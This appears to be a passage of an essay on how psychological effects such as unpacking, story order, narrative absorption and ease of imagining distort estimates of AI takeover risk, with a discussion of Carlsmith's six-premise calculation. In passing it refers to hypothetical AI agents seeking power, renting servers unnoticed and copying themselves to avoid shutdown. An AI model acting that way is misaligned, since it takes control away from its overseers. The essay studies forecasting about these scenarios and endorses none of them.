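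Unpacking a category into examples can also lower its estimated probability. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that this could happen when the examples were unusual, apparently because people then judged the category by its weak examples. A description of AI takeover that began with swarms of microscopic robots might therefore seem less likely than "AI takeover" alone.

These effects don't show which probability is correct, because a list can remind readers of real evidence they had forgotten, in which case the short description led them to underestimate. Support theory predicts that when a question describes one outcome in more detail than the other, people will judge the detailed outcome more likely. Questions about AI catastrophe are easy to unbalance in this way because people who worry about takeover have spent years listing the ways it could happen, while the ways it could fail to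 happen often get a single phrase.

### Political experts and imagined futures

In an experiment reported in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

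Considering each outcome in detail made every one seem more likely to the experts, as expected. Tetlock described them moving from the abstract idea of Canada's disintegration to specific sequences of events, with Quebec seceding and Alberta exploring closer ties with the United States, until it became "increasingly taxing" to keep the other possibilities in mind. The exercise also made their forecasts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that did not happen.

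The experts most affected were "foxes", Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas, when they worked on their own subject. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, forecast worse than foxes in most of his research, but here they were less affected because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities.

This finding applies to AI better than most of the evidence from trivia, because the participants were experts considering large, unfamiliar political changes. Open-minded AI researchers who work through a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about the arrival of superhuman AI, are in roughly the same position as Tetlock's foxes. But the evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from only two topics, and if Quebec had left Canada, the same exercise might have looked like good preparation.

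An expert who noticed that the probabilities added up to 158% could have divided each one by 1.58, which would turn a 30% chance of some outcome into 19%. Respondents can't detect the error this way when a survey covers only the probability of an AI takeover. A respondent who answers 30% implies 70% for everything else, so the total is 100% even if the 30% is inflated.

### The same evidence in story order

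Story structure can affect a judgment even when the facts stay the same. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie showed this with a murder case in which one man had killed another outside a bar. They turned the trial into 119 short statements, as OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes. Some statements fitted the prosecution's story of murder, some the defence's story of self-defence, and others both or neither.

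Mock jurors heard each side's evidence either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or in witness order, which was close to the scattered sequence of the original trial. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defence's was in witness order, 78% of the jurors voted guilty. When the orders were swapped, 31% did. Jurors were most confident when they heard the evidence in story order.

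Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, explains the result by how jurors use evidence. They build a causal account of what happened and then choose the verdict that best fits it, rather than adding up points for and against. Evidence that arrives in order therefore makes one account easier to build. In a later study, 15 of 20 students who thought aloud about a civil case relied mainly on a chronological narrative, and none relied mainly on a list of arguments on each side.

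Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, add that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility and too little to the reliability of its sources and the strength of each inference. If readers treat AI scenarios the same way, they could miss a weak step because the steps around it fit together well. Jurors are less certain when they can construct more than one coherent story, so a second scenario with a different ending might raise more doubt in readers than a list of objections would.

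The experiment comes close to the matched-versions test, because the statements were the same and only their order changed. But the gap of 47 percentage points overstates the effect of story order on a judged probability. It is the gap between the two most extreme arrangements, and it is measured in verdicts. A juror who goes from 45% to 55% sure of guilt may change their verdict, so a small change in belief can change many verdicts. Some jurors who got the defence's evidence in jumbled order may also not have understood the defence at all, which would explain part of the gap.

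A trial also has two stories about one past event. In the debate about AI, takeover has a plot with a beginning and an end, while no takeover could mean thousands of unremarkable futures without a plot. Adding a reassuring story may not balance the two. Hastie cites research in which a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Breaking an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to have the opposite effect, and can make a catastrophe look unlikely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced the most discussed calculation of this kind for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

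| Premise, in brief | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% | 21% |
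| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave every premise a probability of at least 40%, but their product is only about 5%. He called the numbers subjective and unstable, and said his main point was that there is a disturbingly large risk, not exactly how large it is. In May 2022, about a year after first making the report public, he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

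Some of his critics think that the method pushes estimates down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a writer splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a very small number. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone can't refute a 2% forecast, but it is easy to see how the method could have produced an estimate that was too low.

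### Do long chains understate the risk?

One possible mistake is to treat premises as independent when they tend to be true together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if they aren't, each has a 30% chance. Considered separately, every step has a probability of 60%, and multiplying these gives

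$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%.$$

The correct answer averages over the two possible worlds:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3^5) \approx 30\%.$$

The chain gives the wrong result here because its inputs are not the proper conditional probabilities. Each step that occurs is evidence that AI is hard to control, so it makes the next step more likely. The proper conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, and their product is 30%. Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities, so correlation between his premises does not by itself make his calculation wrong.

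It is unclear whether anyone can estimate such conditional probabilities well. To judge the fifth premise, Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which powerful AI systems were already doing enormous damage, and then ask what else would probably be true of that world. Someone who doesn't imagine it fully enough will keep giving answers suited to the present, which would make the later probabilities too low. Silver's 50% chance for every stage looks like an example of this, since surviving four stages is evidence that a candidate can survive the fifth.

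Small errors in the probabilities of individual premises can greatly change their product. Adding 10 percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five premises raises the product from 5% to 12%, and subtracting 10 points from each lowers it to about 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise has a 40% or 50% chance of being true.

The number of stages is also partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument in closely related claims but divides it differently, treating AI systems developing misaligned goals and those systems seeking power as separate claims. A forecaster who reasoned properly would get the same overall probability from either division, but one who tends to assign about 65% to anything uncertain would get 7.5% from six stages and 3.2% from eight.

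Tversky and Kahneman, however, cite several experimental studies in which people's direct estimates of a conjunction were higher than the product of the probabilities they gave for its parts. If a forecaster's overall impression of AI risk is 20% and the product of the premises is 5%, the forecaster may have set the conditional probabilities too low out of caution, or a coherent story may have inflated the overall impression. The arithmetic doesn't show which happened, so the forecaster would have to go back to the premises and judge which number looks wrong.

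The final complaint is that a chain of premises covers only one set of routes to catastrophe. The total probability of a catastrophe is the probability of the chain plus the probability that some premise is false and a catastrophe happens anyway. Carlsmith's third premise, for example, is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. Even if that is false, a careless company could still deploy an unsafe system. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the premises, and called this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

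The 5% figure could easily be too low as an estimate of the total risk of catastrophe. The chain fails in about 95% of cases, and if just one in twenty of those led to catastrophe by another route, the total would rise to about 10%. Support theory gives a reason to expect underestimates here, because people undervalue unlisted possibilities such as "any other route". It also predicts that listing many of these routes would raise the estimate, perhaps too far.

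The same method can also produce high estimates of risk if it is applied to the conditions for survival. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in 2022 that a good outcome needs many things to go right, while disaster can come about in many ways. Suppose safety requires ten conditions, each 90% likely given the previous ones. The chance of safety is then 35%, and the chance of disaster is 65%. This calculation is fair only if all ten conditions are necessary. If people can notice a failure and repair it, a missing condition need not lead to disaster, and the calculation underestimates the chance of safety.

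## How absorption in a story changes beliefs

Carlsmith's readers have to stop at every premise and decide how probable it is. Mara's story doesn't require this, and a reader who wants to know what happens next is unlikely to stop and ask whether an agent could really rent those servers. Psychologists call this absorption *narrative transportation*, a state in which a story takes up a person's attention, imagery and emotion. The name comes from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared readers to travellers who lose sight of home for a while and come back "somewhat changed by the journey".

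*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced a questionnaire that measures how absorbed readers are in a story. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. Some statements are about attention ("I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it"), some are about emotion, and four are about whether the reader had a vivid image of particular characters. The main story was a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students who read it averaged about 74, compared with 62 for those who read a version of the same length in which the girl only giggles at a clown's bubbles.

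The more absorbed students also held beliefs that fitted the murder story better. Two of the questions were close to probability estimates. Students chose how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States, from eight options between every ten minutes and every month, and how often this happens at an Ohio mall, from eight options between every week and every 50 years. In the largest experiment with this story (274 students), the more absorbed half scored 11.56 out of 16 on these two questions and the less absorbed half 10.78. If each option were a fixed multiple of the next, that multiple would be about three, and the gap would mean that the more absorbed half thought fatal stabbings were about one and a half times as frequent. For a rare event, that is a difference of a little over 0.4 in log-odds.

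The students who became more absorbed may have differed from the others to begin with. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had measured weeks earlier, and found that those earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed. Absorption was associated with changes in beliefs about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just, but they did not list beliefs about how often stabbings happen among those that changed.

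Green and Brock found it difficult to change how absorbed readers were. They told some students to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old while reading a story about a murder, but several got too caught up in the story to keep looking. The instruction worked better with a milder story about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and refuse to harm each other. Readers who looked for hard words scored 59 for absorption, and those who read normally scored 64. Agreement with beliefs about loyalty that fitted the story was 4.86 out of 7 among those who read normally, 4.65 among those who looked for hard words, and 4.50 among people who had not read it.

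This is the best evidence in the paper that absorption itself matters, but the readers who were hunting for words also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock controlled for memory using a true-or-false test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, though it was when they controlled for another measure of comprehension. Beliefs about loyalty are also very different from forecasts.

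### Why absorbed readers might object less

Green and Brock suggested several ways in which absorption could change beliefs. Vivid imagery may make the events seem more like the reader's own experience. Emotion may attach the reader to the characters and so to their beliefs. An absorbed reader may also have little attention left for thinking of objections (counterarguing), or may not want to spoil the story by doing so. This last idea builds on the older view that disbelief takes effort.

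To measure objections, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the mall story and circle its "false notes", anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 each, and the less absorbed half about 11. Absorption may have kept readers from noticing false notes, as the theory predicts, or readers who noticed them early may never have become absorbed. The experiment was too small to test whether having fewer objections explained the readers' beliefs.

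A reader of Mara's story might find it implausible that a purchasing agent could rent servers in three countries without anyone noticing until the bill arrives. That doubt is also an objection to the third premise, that some agents will be able to prevent a shutdown. Readers who are too absorbed in the story to think of the objection will overrate the argument, which they might not do if they read the numbered version instead.

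Knowing that a story is fiction may not do much to stop it from changing beliefs. Green and Brock told some students that the mall story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not reliably affect absorption and rarely affected beliefs. Many students forgot the label, so in the experiment with the boy and his dog, Green and Brock had everyone confirm it before reading, and the result was the same. But experiments of this size can't establish that fact and fiction have equal effects, and a stabbing in a mall is believable whatever the label. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* reports that among 152 students, those who found a story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. The findings may therefore apply better to a story about a purchasing agent than to one about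 a robot war.

### Stories compared with no message and with plain messages

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 377 findings from 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 participants. The stories were films, television series, radio dramas and podcasts, and ranged from health campaigns to *The Hunger Games*. The audience's beliefs moved towards the story's message by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.55), compared with the beliefs of people who got no message or an unrelated one. If credences in an AI takeover had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier calculation for repetition, an effect of this size would move them by about 8 points.

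This average is an imperfect guide to the effects of films. Where there was no clear prediction about the direction of an effect, Rahmani and colleagues recorded its size without its sign, which can only push the average up. Across all outcomes, the effect was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, where people watched or listened in more ordinary circumstances, and the interval for the field experiments included zero. Effects measured after more than a day averaged 0.20, against 0.27 immediately, but almost every study that tracked the same audience over time found a decline. Stories made purely as entertainment had about the same effect (0.24) as those that experts had designed to teach something (0.23).

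The larger problem is that comparing a story with no message cannot separate the effect of the story form from the effect of the information in it. Someone who watches a drama about cervical cancer may learn facts about screening, and should change their beliefs as a result. The matched-versions test needs a plain message with the same information, and only 14 of the 77 comparisons had one. In those comparisons, stories changed beliefs by an average of 0.008 standard deviations more than plain messages did, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.34. If the standard deviation is again 25 points, the interval runs from 8 points below the plain message to 8.5 points above it. The best estimate is that telling the same facts as a story makes almost no difference to belief, but it is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of repetition.

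Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found a similar result in a different set of studies. They combined 14 studies, some using printed stories, that compared a single story with a single plain message and measured the effects both immediately and later. At both times, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than plain messages did, but the two did not differ in their effect on beliefs. Some of the same experiments probably appear in both analyses, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

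The probability someone assigns to an AI takeover is a belief, while their support for stricter rules on AI companies is an attitude. On this evidence, a story could increase support for the rules more than a list of premises would, without making people think a takeover is any more likely. However, the beliefs in these studies differ a lot from a forecast. Many concern health, where the storyteller knows the answer and the audience can look it up.

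Rahmani and colleagues also point out that the people in these experiments sat through whatever the researchers gave them. People outside the laboratory choose what to watch or read. Participants in several of the studies enjoyed the story more than the plain version, and the main advantage of stories may be that more people are willing to watch them. Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Carlsmith's report. Even if a story and an argument affected everyone who finished them equally, most people would still get their idea of AI risk from stories.

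### Whether stories persuade by being easy

If stories do have an advantage, processing fluency could explain it. Bullock, Shulman and Huskey (2021), in *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand*, tested this with 554 students. Most listened to a 3-minute-40-second recording about the dangers of too much caffeine, while a small control group heard nothing. In the story version, someone ends up "drenched in sweat, burning up, and hyperventilating". For the plain version, the researchers took out the character and the plot, kept the facts, and numbered the paragraphs in random order. They also added white noise to half of the recordings to make them harder to listen to.

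Students found the story slightly easier to process, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. But it did not persuade them more. They rated the plain version as the more persuasive of the two (5.60 against 5.38), and the versions did not differ reliably on any of the other four outcomes. Some of the story's ease may also have come from its order, since a fact sheet in a sensible sequence would be easier to follow than one in a random sequence. (Order alone made a large difference in the murder trial.)

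The title of the paper rests on a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a story into a part that passes through ease and a part that does not. The part that passes through ease, the indirect effect, is

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b,$$

where *a* is how much easier the story is to process and *b* is how much more persuasive a message seems for each extra point of ease. Bullock and colleagues found a positive indirect effect on four of the five outcomes. To see how this is possible when the story was less persuasive overall, suppose that *b* is 0.5 for persuasiveness. The indirect effect is then 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.11. The total difference was −0.22, so something else about the story must have lowered its persuasiveness by 0.33. One candidate is that students identified less with the character in the story than with the "students" or "workers" whom the plain version mentioned.

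A mediation analysis can't show that ease *caused* the persuasion. The researchers chose at random who heard the story, so *a* is an experimental result, but *b* is only a correlation because they didn't control who found the recording easy. Students who were alert or already interested in caffeine might have found the message easier and also rated it more highly, which would make *b* positive even if ease had no effect. The researchers also assigned the white noise at random, and it changed ease by 0.40 points, so it offered a cleaner test. But none of the paper's four hypotheses was about whether students who heard the noise were less persuaded.

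The story had an indirect effect on every outcome except the one most like a forecast, which was students' ratings of how likely they were to have a caffeine overdose that needed medical attention. Those ratings averaged 2.67 out of 7, and the story did not raise them, even compared with hearing nothing. It did raise ratings of how serious an overdose would be. Students know how much coffee they drink, which may have kept their estimates steady, and few people have comparable knowledge about an AI takeover. Still, a message can make a danger seem worse without making it seem more likely, and people already know that permanently losing control of the world would be bad.

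### Stories that are hard to read

Walter, Bilandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive approach to narrative persuasion*, varied how hard a story was to read while keeping its words the same. Participants read a first-person account by a 29-year-old woman with terminal brain cancer who had decided to die with a doctor's help, either in clear print or in a blurred, overexposed version. Average support for assisted dying did not differ reliably between the two versions in either of two studies. In the first, with 204 people, it was 4.07 out of 7 for the blurred text and 4.09 for the clear one. In the second, with 558 people, it was 4.18 for the blurred text and 4.34 for the clear one.

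The blur did affect how sure people were of their views. In the first study, certainty was 4.86 out of 7 after the blurred text and 5.34 after the clear one. The second study used a method that Schwarz, one of its authors, recommends for separating content from feeling. Before reading, participants watched an optical illusion. The researchers told some of them that it would make reading easier and others that it would make reading harder. People who then read the blurred text were less certain if they had expected it to be easy (4.76) than if they had expected it to be hard (5.36). Both groups read the same blurred text, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference well. However, the researchers did not check whether participants believed what they were told about the illusion.

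People who felt more difficulty also reported less absorption and more counterarguing, as transportation theory predicts. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying were closer together when they were less certain, which Walter and colleagues take as a sign that difficulty can moderate strong views. These findings are again correlations.

If that is right, a hard-to-read account of an AI takeover might make readers less sure of their forecasts, and so raise a forecast of 1% and lower a forecast of 90%. These changes could cancel out in the average.

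### Strong and weak facts

Whether less counterarguing helps the storyteller depends on how good their facts are. Krause and Rucker's *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments on when to put facts in a story and when to give them alone. Stories made the facts more persuasive in some conditions and less persuasive in others, which Krause and Rucker attribute to the way stories reduce counterarguing.

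In a simple model of how this could happen, readers who examine facts closely are more impressed by strong facts than by weak ones. Absorbed readers examine the facts less closely, so they criticize weak facts less and give strong facts less credit. Suppose careful readers would put the probability of an AI takeover at 30% after reading a strong argument and 10% after reading a weak one. If absorption halved this difference around the same midpoint, readers absorbed in a story would put the probability at 25% after the strong argument and 15% after the weak one.

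Under this model, an experimenter who ran the matched-versions test with only a weak argument would find that stories raise estimates of AI risk, while one who used only a strong argument would find that stories lower them. Each result would be correct for the argument tested. To measure how much stories weaken readers' ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones, an experimenter would need four texts, with a strong and a weak argument each in story and non-story form. The model would also explain how stories could do harm while having almost no average effect on belief, since their opposite effects on strong and weak arguments would largely cancel out.

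### Whether vividness matters by itself

Mara's story has a plot and a person to care about as well as vivid detail, and their effects are hard to separate. Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, analysed 132 effects from 76 published and unpublished articles on transportation, the largest pool of evidence on the question. They define transportation as empathy with the characters combined with mental images of the plot, so a link between transportation and belief in these articles can't show how much the images contribute without the empathy.

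Green and Brock's data suggest that imagery contributes little by itself. When they split their questionnaire into attention, emotion and imagery, the separate parts reliably predicted beliefs and feelings about the characters in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Only the full score predicted beliefs consistently across the three experiments with the mall story. Readers also found the version with the clown far less absorbing, although it kept much of the original imagery. The samples were small and only four questions covered imagery, so this is weak evidence against an effect of vividness, but it suggests that adding sensory detail to a forecast will have little effect unless something in the story matters to the reader.

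### Stories about the reader's own life

Readers may care most about themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a future event affects their own lives. It asks about their circumstances, writes a personal opening, and suggests how to continue whenever they pause. The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding. In the story, the cuts had left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read a story that experts had written about the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

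The researchers then measured how close the risk felt, with statements such as "Levels of scientific funding feel relevant to my life", and what people thought about policy. The effects of writing a personal story, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
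| Attitudes, against the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not reliable) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by nearly the same amount, but attitudes changed much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. Among participants who were more familiar with science funding, the personal story had almost no effect on attitudes. The explanation is reasonable, although the researchers also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, from two items to seven. If it is right, AI risk in late 2026 probably resembles science funding more than satellites.

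The experiments don't isolate the effect of story form. The experts' story about science described a girl whose cancer was cured, so it contained different facts from a story about a long wait for a doctor. Many participants in the satellite experiment said they had learned something, such as that card payments can depend on satellites. Anyone who learns this has a good reason to care more about protecting satellites.

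Absorption seems to have played a smaller part than transportation theory suggests. In a mediation analysis of both experiments, most of the indirect effect on attitudes passed through closeness alone, and none passed through absorption alone. The researchers had not assigned closeness at random, so this result has the same weakness as the caffeine study. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the result only if it were fairly strongly related to both closeness and attitudes, which makes the result more credible but not conclusive.

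Neither experiment measured how likely participants thought the event was. Their support for spending money on satellite security doesn't show this, because it also depends on how bad they thought an attack would be. Someone who writes about being stranded without a working bank card may decide that an attack would be worse than they had thought, without changing their estimate of its probability. The same could happen to someone who writes about their own life after an AI takeover.

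Personal detail also gave participants something to disbelieve. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons they gave both for the science story working and for it failing. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms were about plausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The satellite story still changed attitudes on average. But a reader who could accept that an AI agent might copy itself to avoid a shutdown may dismiss the whole story if it also has agents running the ports by autumn.

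## When familiarity or difficulty lowers belief

How familiar a scenario seems, or how hard it is to imagine, can also make people believe it less. If it is hard to imagine, they may take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. If it comes to mind very easily, they may suspect that the ease has nothing to do with how likely it is and correct for it, which psychologists call *discounting*. They may also doubt a scenario because it reminds them of science fiction.

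### Events that are hard to imagine

Imagining an event usually makes it seem more likely, but most experiments on this use events that people can picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when people struggle to imagine the event. Participants imagined the symptoms of a disease and judged how likely they were to get it. According to Big Think, those who imagined tiredness or aching muscles thought the disease more likely, while those who had to imagine an inflamed liver or a malfunctioning nervous system thought it less likely.

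This looks like an error, since the difficulty of picturing a liver has no bearing on how common a disease is. The result may not carry over to AI. The participants were judging a risk to their own bodies, and a hidden organ is hard to picture for a different reason than a political change that has no single scene.

A more recent experiment studied imagined events that combine unrelated parts of a person's life. Van Mulukom, Schacter and colleagues (2015), in *The degree of disparateness of event details modulates future simulation construction, plausibility, and recall*, analysed data from 23 young adults. Each participant chose three separate social groups, such as relatives, university friends and colleagues, and listed 30 people, 30 places and 30 objects for each group. About a week later, they imagined future events that each involved one person, one place and one object, with eight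 seconds for each event.

Participants found these events harder to imagine when the three details came from different groups, and rated them as much less plausible. The average gap in plausibility was 2.59 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants, which implies that almost everyone showed it. But this may not be a bias. Participants also said that the mixed details were less likely to occur together in real life, and they were surely right that, for example, a grandmother is rarely at rugby practice. Because the mixed events were both harder to imagine and less likely, we can't tell from the experiment how much the difficulty lowered the ratings.

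In a surprise test, participants also remembered the mixed events less well, recalling the missing detail for 59% of them and 72% of the others. Someone who finds a scenario implausible because its parts seem unrelated may therefore also be less likely to think of it later.

### Struggling to think of examples

Difficulty recalling examples can also lower belief. In a 1991 study, Schwarz and colleagues asked people to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate how assertive they were. Those who described 12 had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves lower, apparently because 12 examples were hard to recall. Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect.

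Schwarz (2005), in *When Thinking Feels Difficult*, also applied the idea to medical risks. Someone who struggles to name eight things they do that could cause heart disease may conclude that their risk is low. In a survey about AI, this would work against the unpacking effect. Support theory predicts that credences will rise when a researcher lists eight ways for humanity to lose control. But if respondents have to think of the eight ways themselves, many will run out after three or four and might decide that a loss of control is unlikely.

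This effect may not matter much, or even exist. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies. In experiments that followed the original design, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgment was 0.25, or a gap of about half a standard deviation between the groups. Their preferred corrections for unpublished studies reduced the correlation to 0.16–0.19, or a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

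Only a third to a half of the effect seemed to come from how easy it felt to think of examples. One possible explanation for the rest is that people who keep searching for examples also think of counterexamples. A respondent who lowered their estimate after trying to list eight routes to an AI takeover might have thought of some good objections while making the list.

*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) argues that selective publication could explain the entire effect. Seven results in the earlier analysis came from samples of fewer than ten people and strongly influenced its estimate. When larger studies counted for more, the corrected effect was close to zero. A new analysis of 128 published results also gave an estimate near zero. Of those results, 83% were statistically significant, but their strength implied that only about 8% of all the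 tests researchers had run would have been significant.

Large replications support the critique. One with a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people found no effect. Groncki and colleagues (2021) ran four studies, one of them with 661 people. In three of the four, the longer list felt harder to produce, as intended, but there was no evidence that this changed how assertive people thought they were. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm report two preregistered experiments with 392 people that changed how easy recall felt but not how much people liked things. These failures are informative because the participants noticed the difficulty but didn't use it in their judgments.

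There may be exceptions. In three studies that Replication Index singles out for their strong results, people thought a shop was cheaper after recalling a few low-priced items than after recalling many. The suggested reason is that people have little settled information about a shop's prices but have known for years how assertive they are. Most people also have little settled information about AI takeover, so the effect might occur there too. But this is a guess based on the few results that held up, and a survey would probably not change many credences just by asking for a long list.

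### Correcting for ease

People sometimes discount how easily something comes to mind when they can see why it does. In *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks*, Oppenheimer (2004) had people estimate how common various surnames are. A famous person's surname comes to mind easily, so people using the availability heuristic should judge it common. But participants took the fame into account and did not rely on ease of recall. They did not rely on it for their own surnames either.

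Someone who can instantly picture a robot uprising, and knows the picture comes from *The Terminator*, might discount that ease in the same way. But participants in the experiment by Bell and colleagues kept trusting familiar claims even when most of those claims came from advertising. People may discount ease only when its source is as obvious as fame is for a surname.

The size of the correction matters too. Familiarity from cinema isn't evidence either way, so the right correction removes exactly what familiarity added. Suppose the argument alone would give someone a credence of 10%, and ease adds 0.4 in log-odds, raising it to 14%. Subtracting 0.4 brings the credence back to 10%, but subtracting 1.0 lowers it to about 6%. People can't feel how much of their credence comes from ease, so we have no reason to expect them to correct by the right amount.

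People seem to correct too far in some of the ease-of-retrieval studies. The researchers gave participants another explanation for the difficulty, such as music playing during the task. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that such explanations tended to reverse the effect instead of just removing it.

The reversal has a simpler explanation, though. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) point out that people can judge their memory of childhood by how easily they recall events or by how much they recall. If people attribute the difficulty to the music, they can still judge by the amount, and 12 examples are better evidence than 6. Participants may have switched to judging by what they remembered, which would be an improvement.

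A reader who discounts the ease of Mara's story could likewise rely on the premises. But someone who knows no argument that AI might take over, apart from the films, has nothing else to rely on and may end up with a credence near zero.

### Imagining a different past

De Brigard and colleagues found that repeatedly imagining something can make it easier to imagine but seem less plausible. They analysed data from 30 students who had recalled good, bad and neutral events from their own lives. A week later, the students imagined these events turning out differently. For example, one student whose trip to the cinema had failed because a friend's credit card didn't work imagined that the card had worked. The next day, the students imagined half of the alternatives once and the other half four times, and rated them from 1 to 5.

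| Alternative to a real event | Plausibility, imagined once | Plausibility, four times | Ease, imagined once | Ease, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than what happened | 2.89 | 2.59 | 3.52 | 3.96 |
| Worse than what happened | 3.02 | 2.86 | 3.68 | 4.08 |
| Neutral | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.85 |

The students may not have been discounting, since nothing suggests they noticed the ease and corrected for it. De Brigard and colleagues think each repetition adds detail, which makes the differences from what really happened more obvious. A future event has no known outcome to compare it with, which would explain why repetition tends to make future events seem more plausible.

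Some of the best-known stories about AI takeover are set on dates that have now passed. In *Terminator 2*, a military AI called Skynet becomes self-aware in August 1997 and launches nuclear missiles. Anyone who imagines this today is imagining an alternative to what they know happened. If the explanation is right, imagining the scene again should make it seem less plausible, and people might extend that impression to takeovers that could still happen. The absence of such an attack in August 1997 shows that the film's version didn't happen, but it is only very weak evidence about the coming decades.

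### Films and "killer robots"

Discounting requires a feeling of ease, but an association with fiction could lower a credence without that feeling, if a person recognises a film plot and concludes that the scenario isn't serious. However, *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on cognitive and social psychology to argue that stories can also influence which developments in a new technology people think most likely, and how they weigh its risks. In an experiment by Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterwards than people who watched a different film. They didn't necessarily think such robots were more likely, since a person can have a clear idea of a machine without expecting anyone to build it.

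The most relevant experiments concern autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of scaremongering. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this charge in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons", and the other half answered the same question about "killer robots". Another question compared dry military language with a reference to "lethal robots". The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of respondents strongly.

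Carpenter had considered that the label might frighten people or lead them to belittle the issue. Her result is evidence against a large average effect in either direction, but the two effects could have cancelled out.

She and Kevin Young later looked for differences between people and summarised the results for Good Authority. Their sample was also 1,000 Americans, possibly the same people, so the two reports may not be independent. Respondents said which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Answering the film questions first had no significant effect overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they answered the film questions first.

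The first of these differences is only a correlation, since heavy viewers may differ from other people in many ways. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only among the most devoted fans. Reminding them of fiction seems to have strengthened an existing concern rather than led them to dismiss the threat as science fiction.

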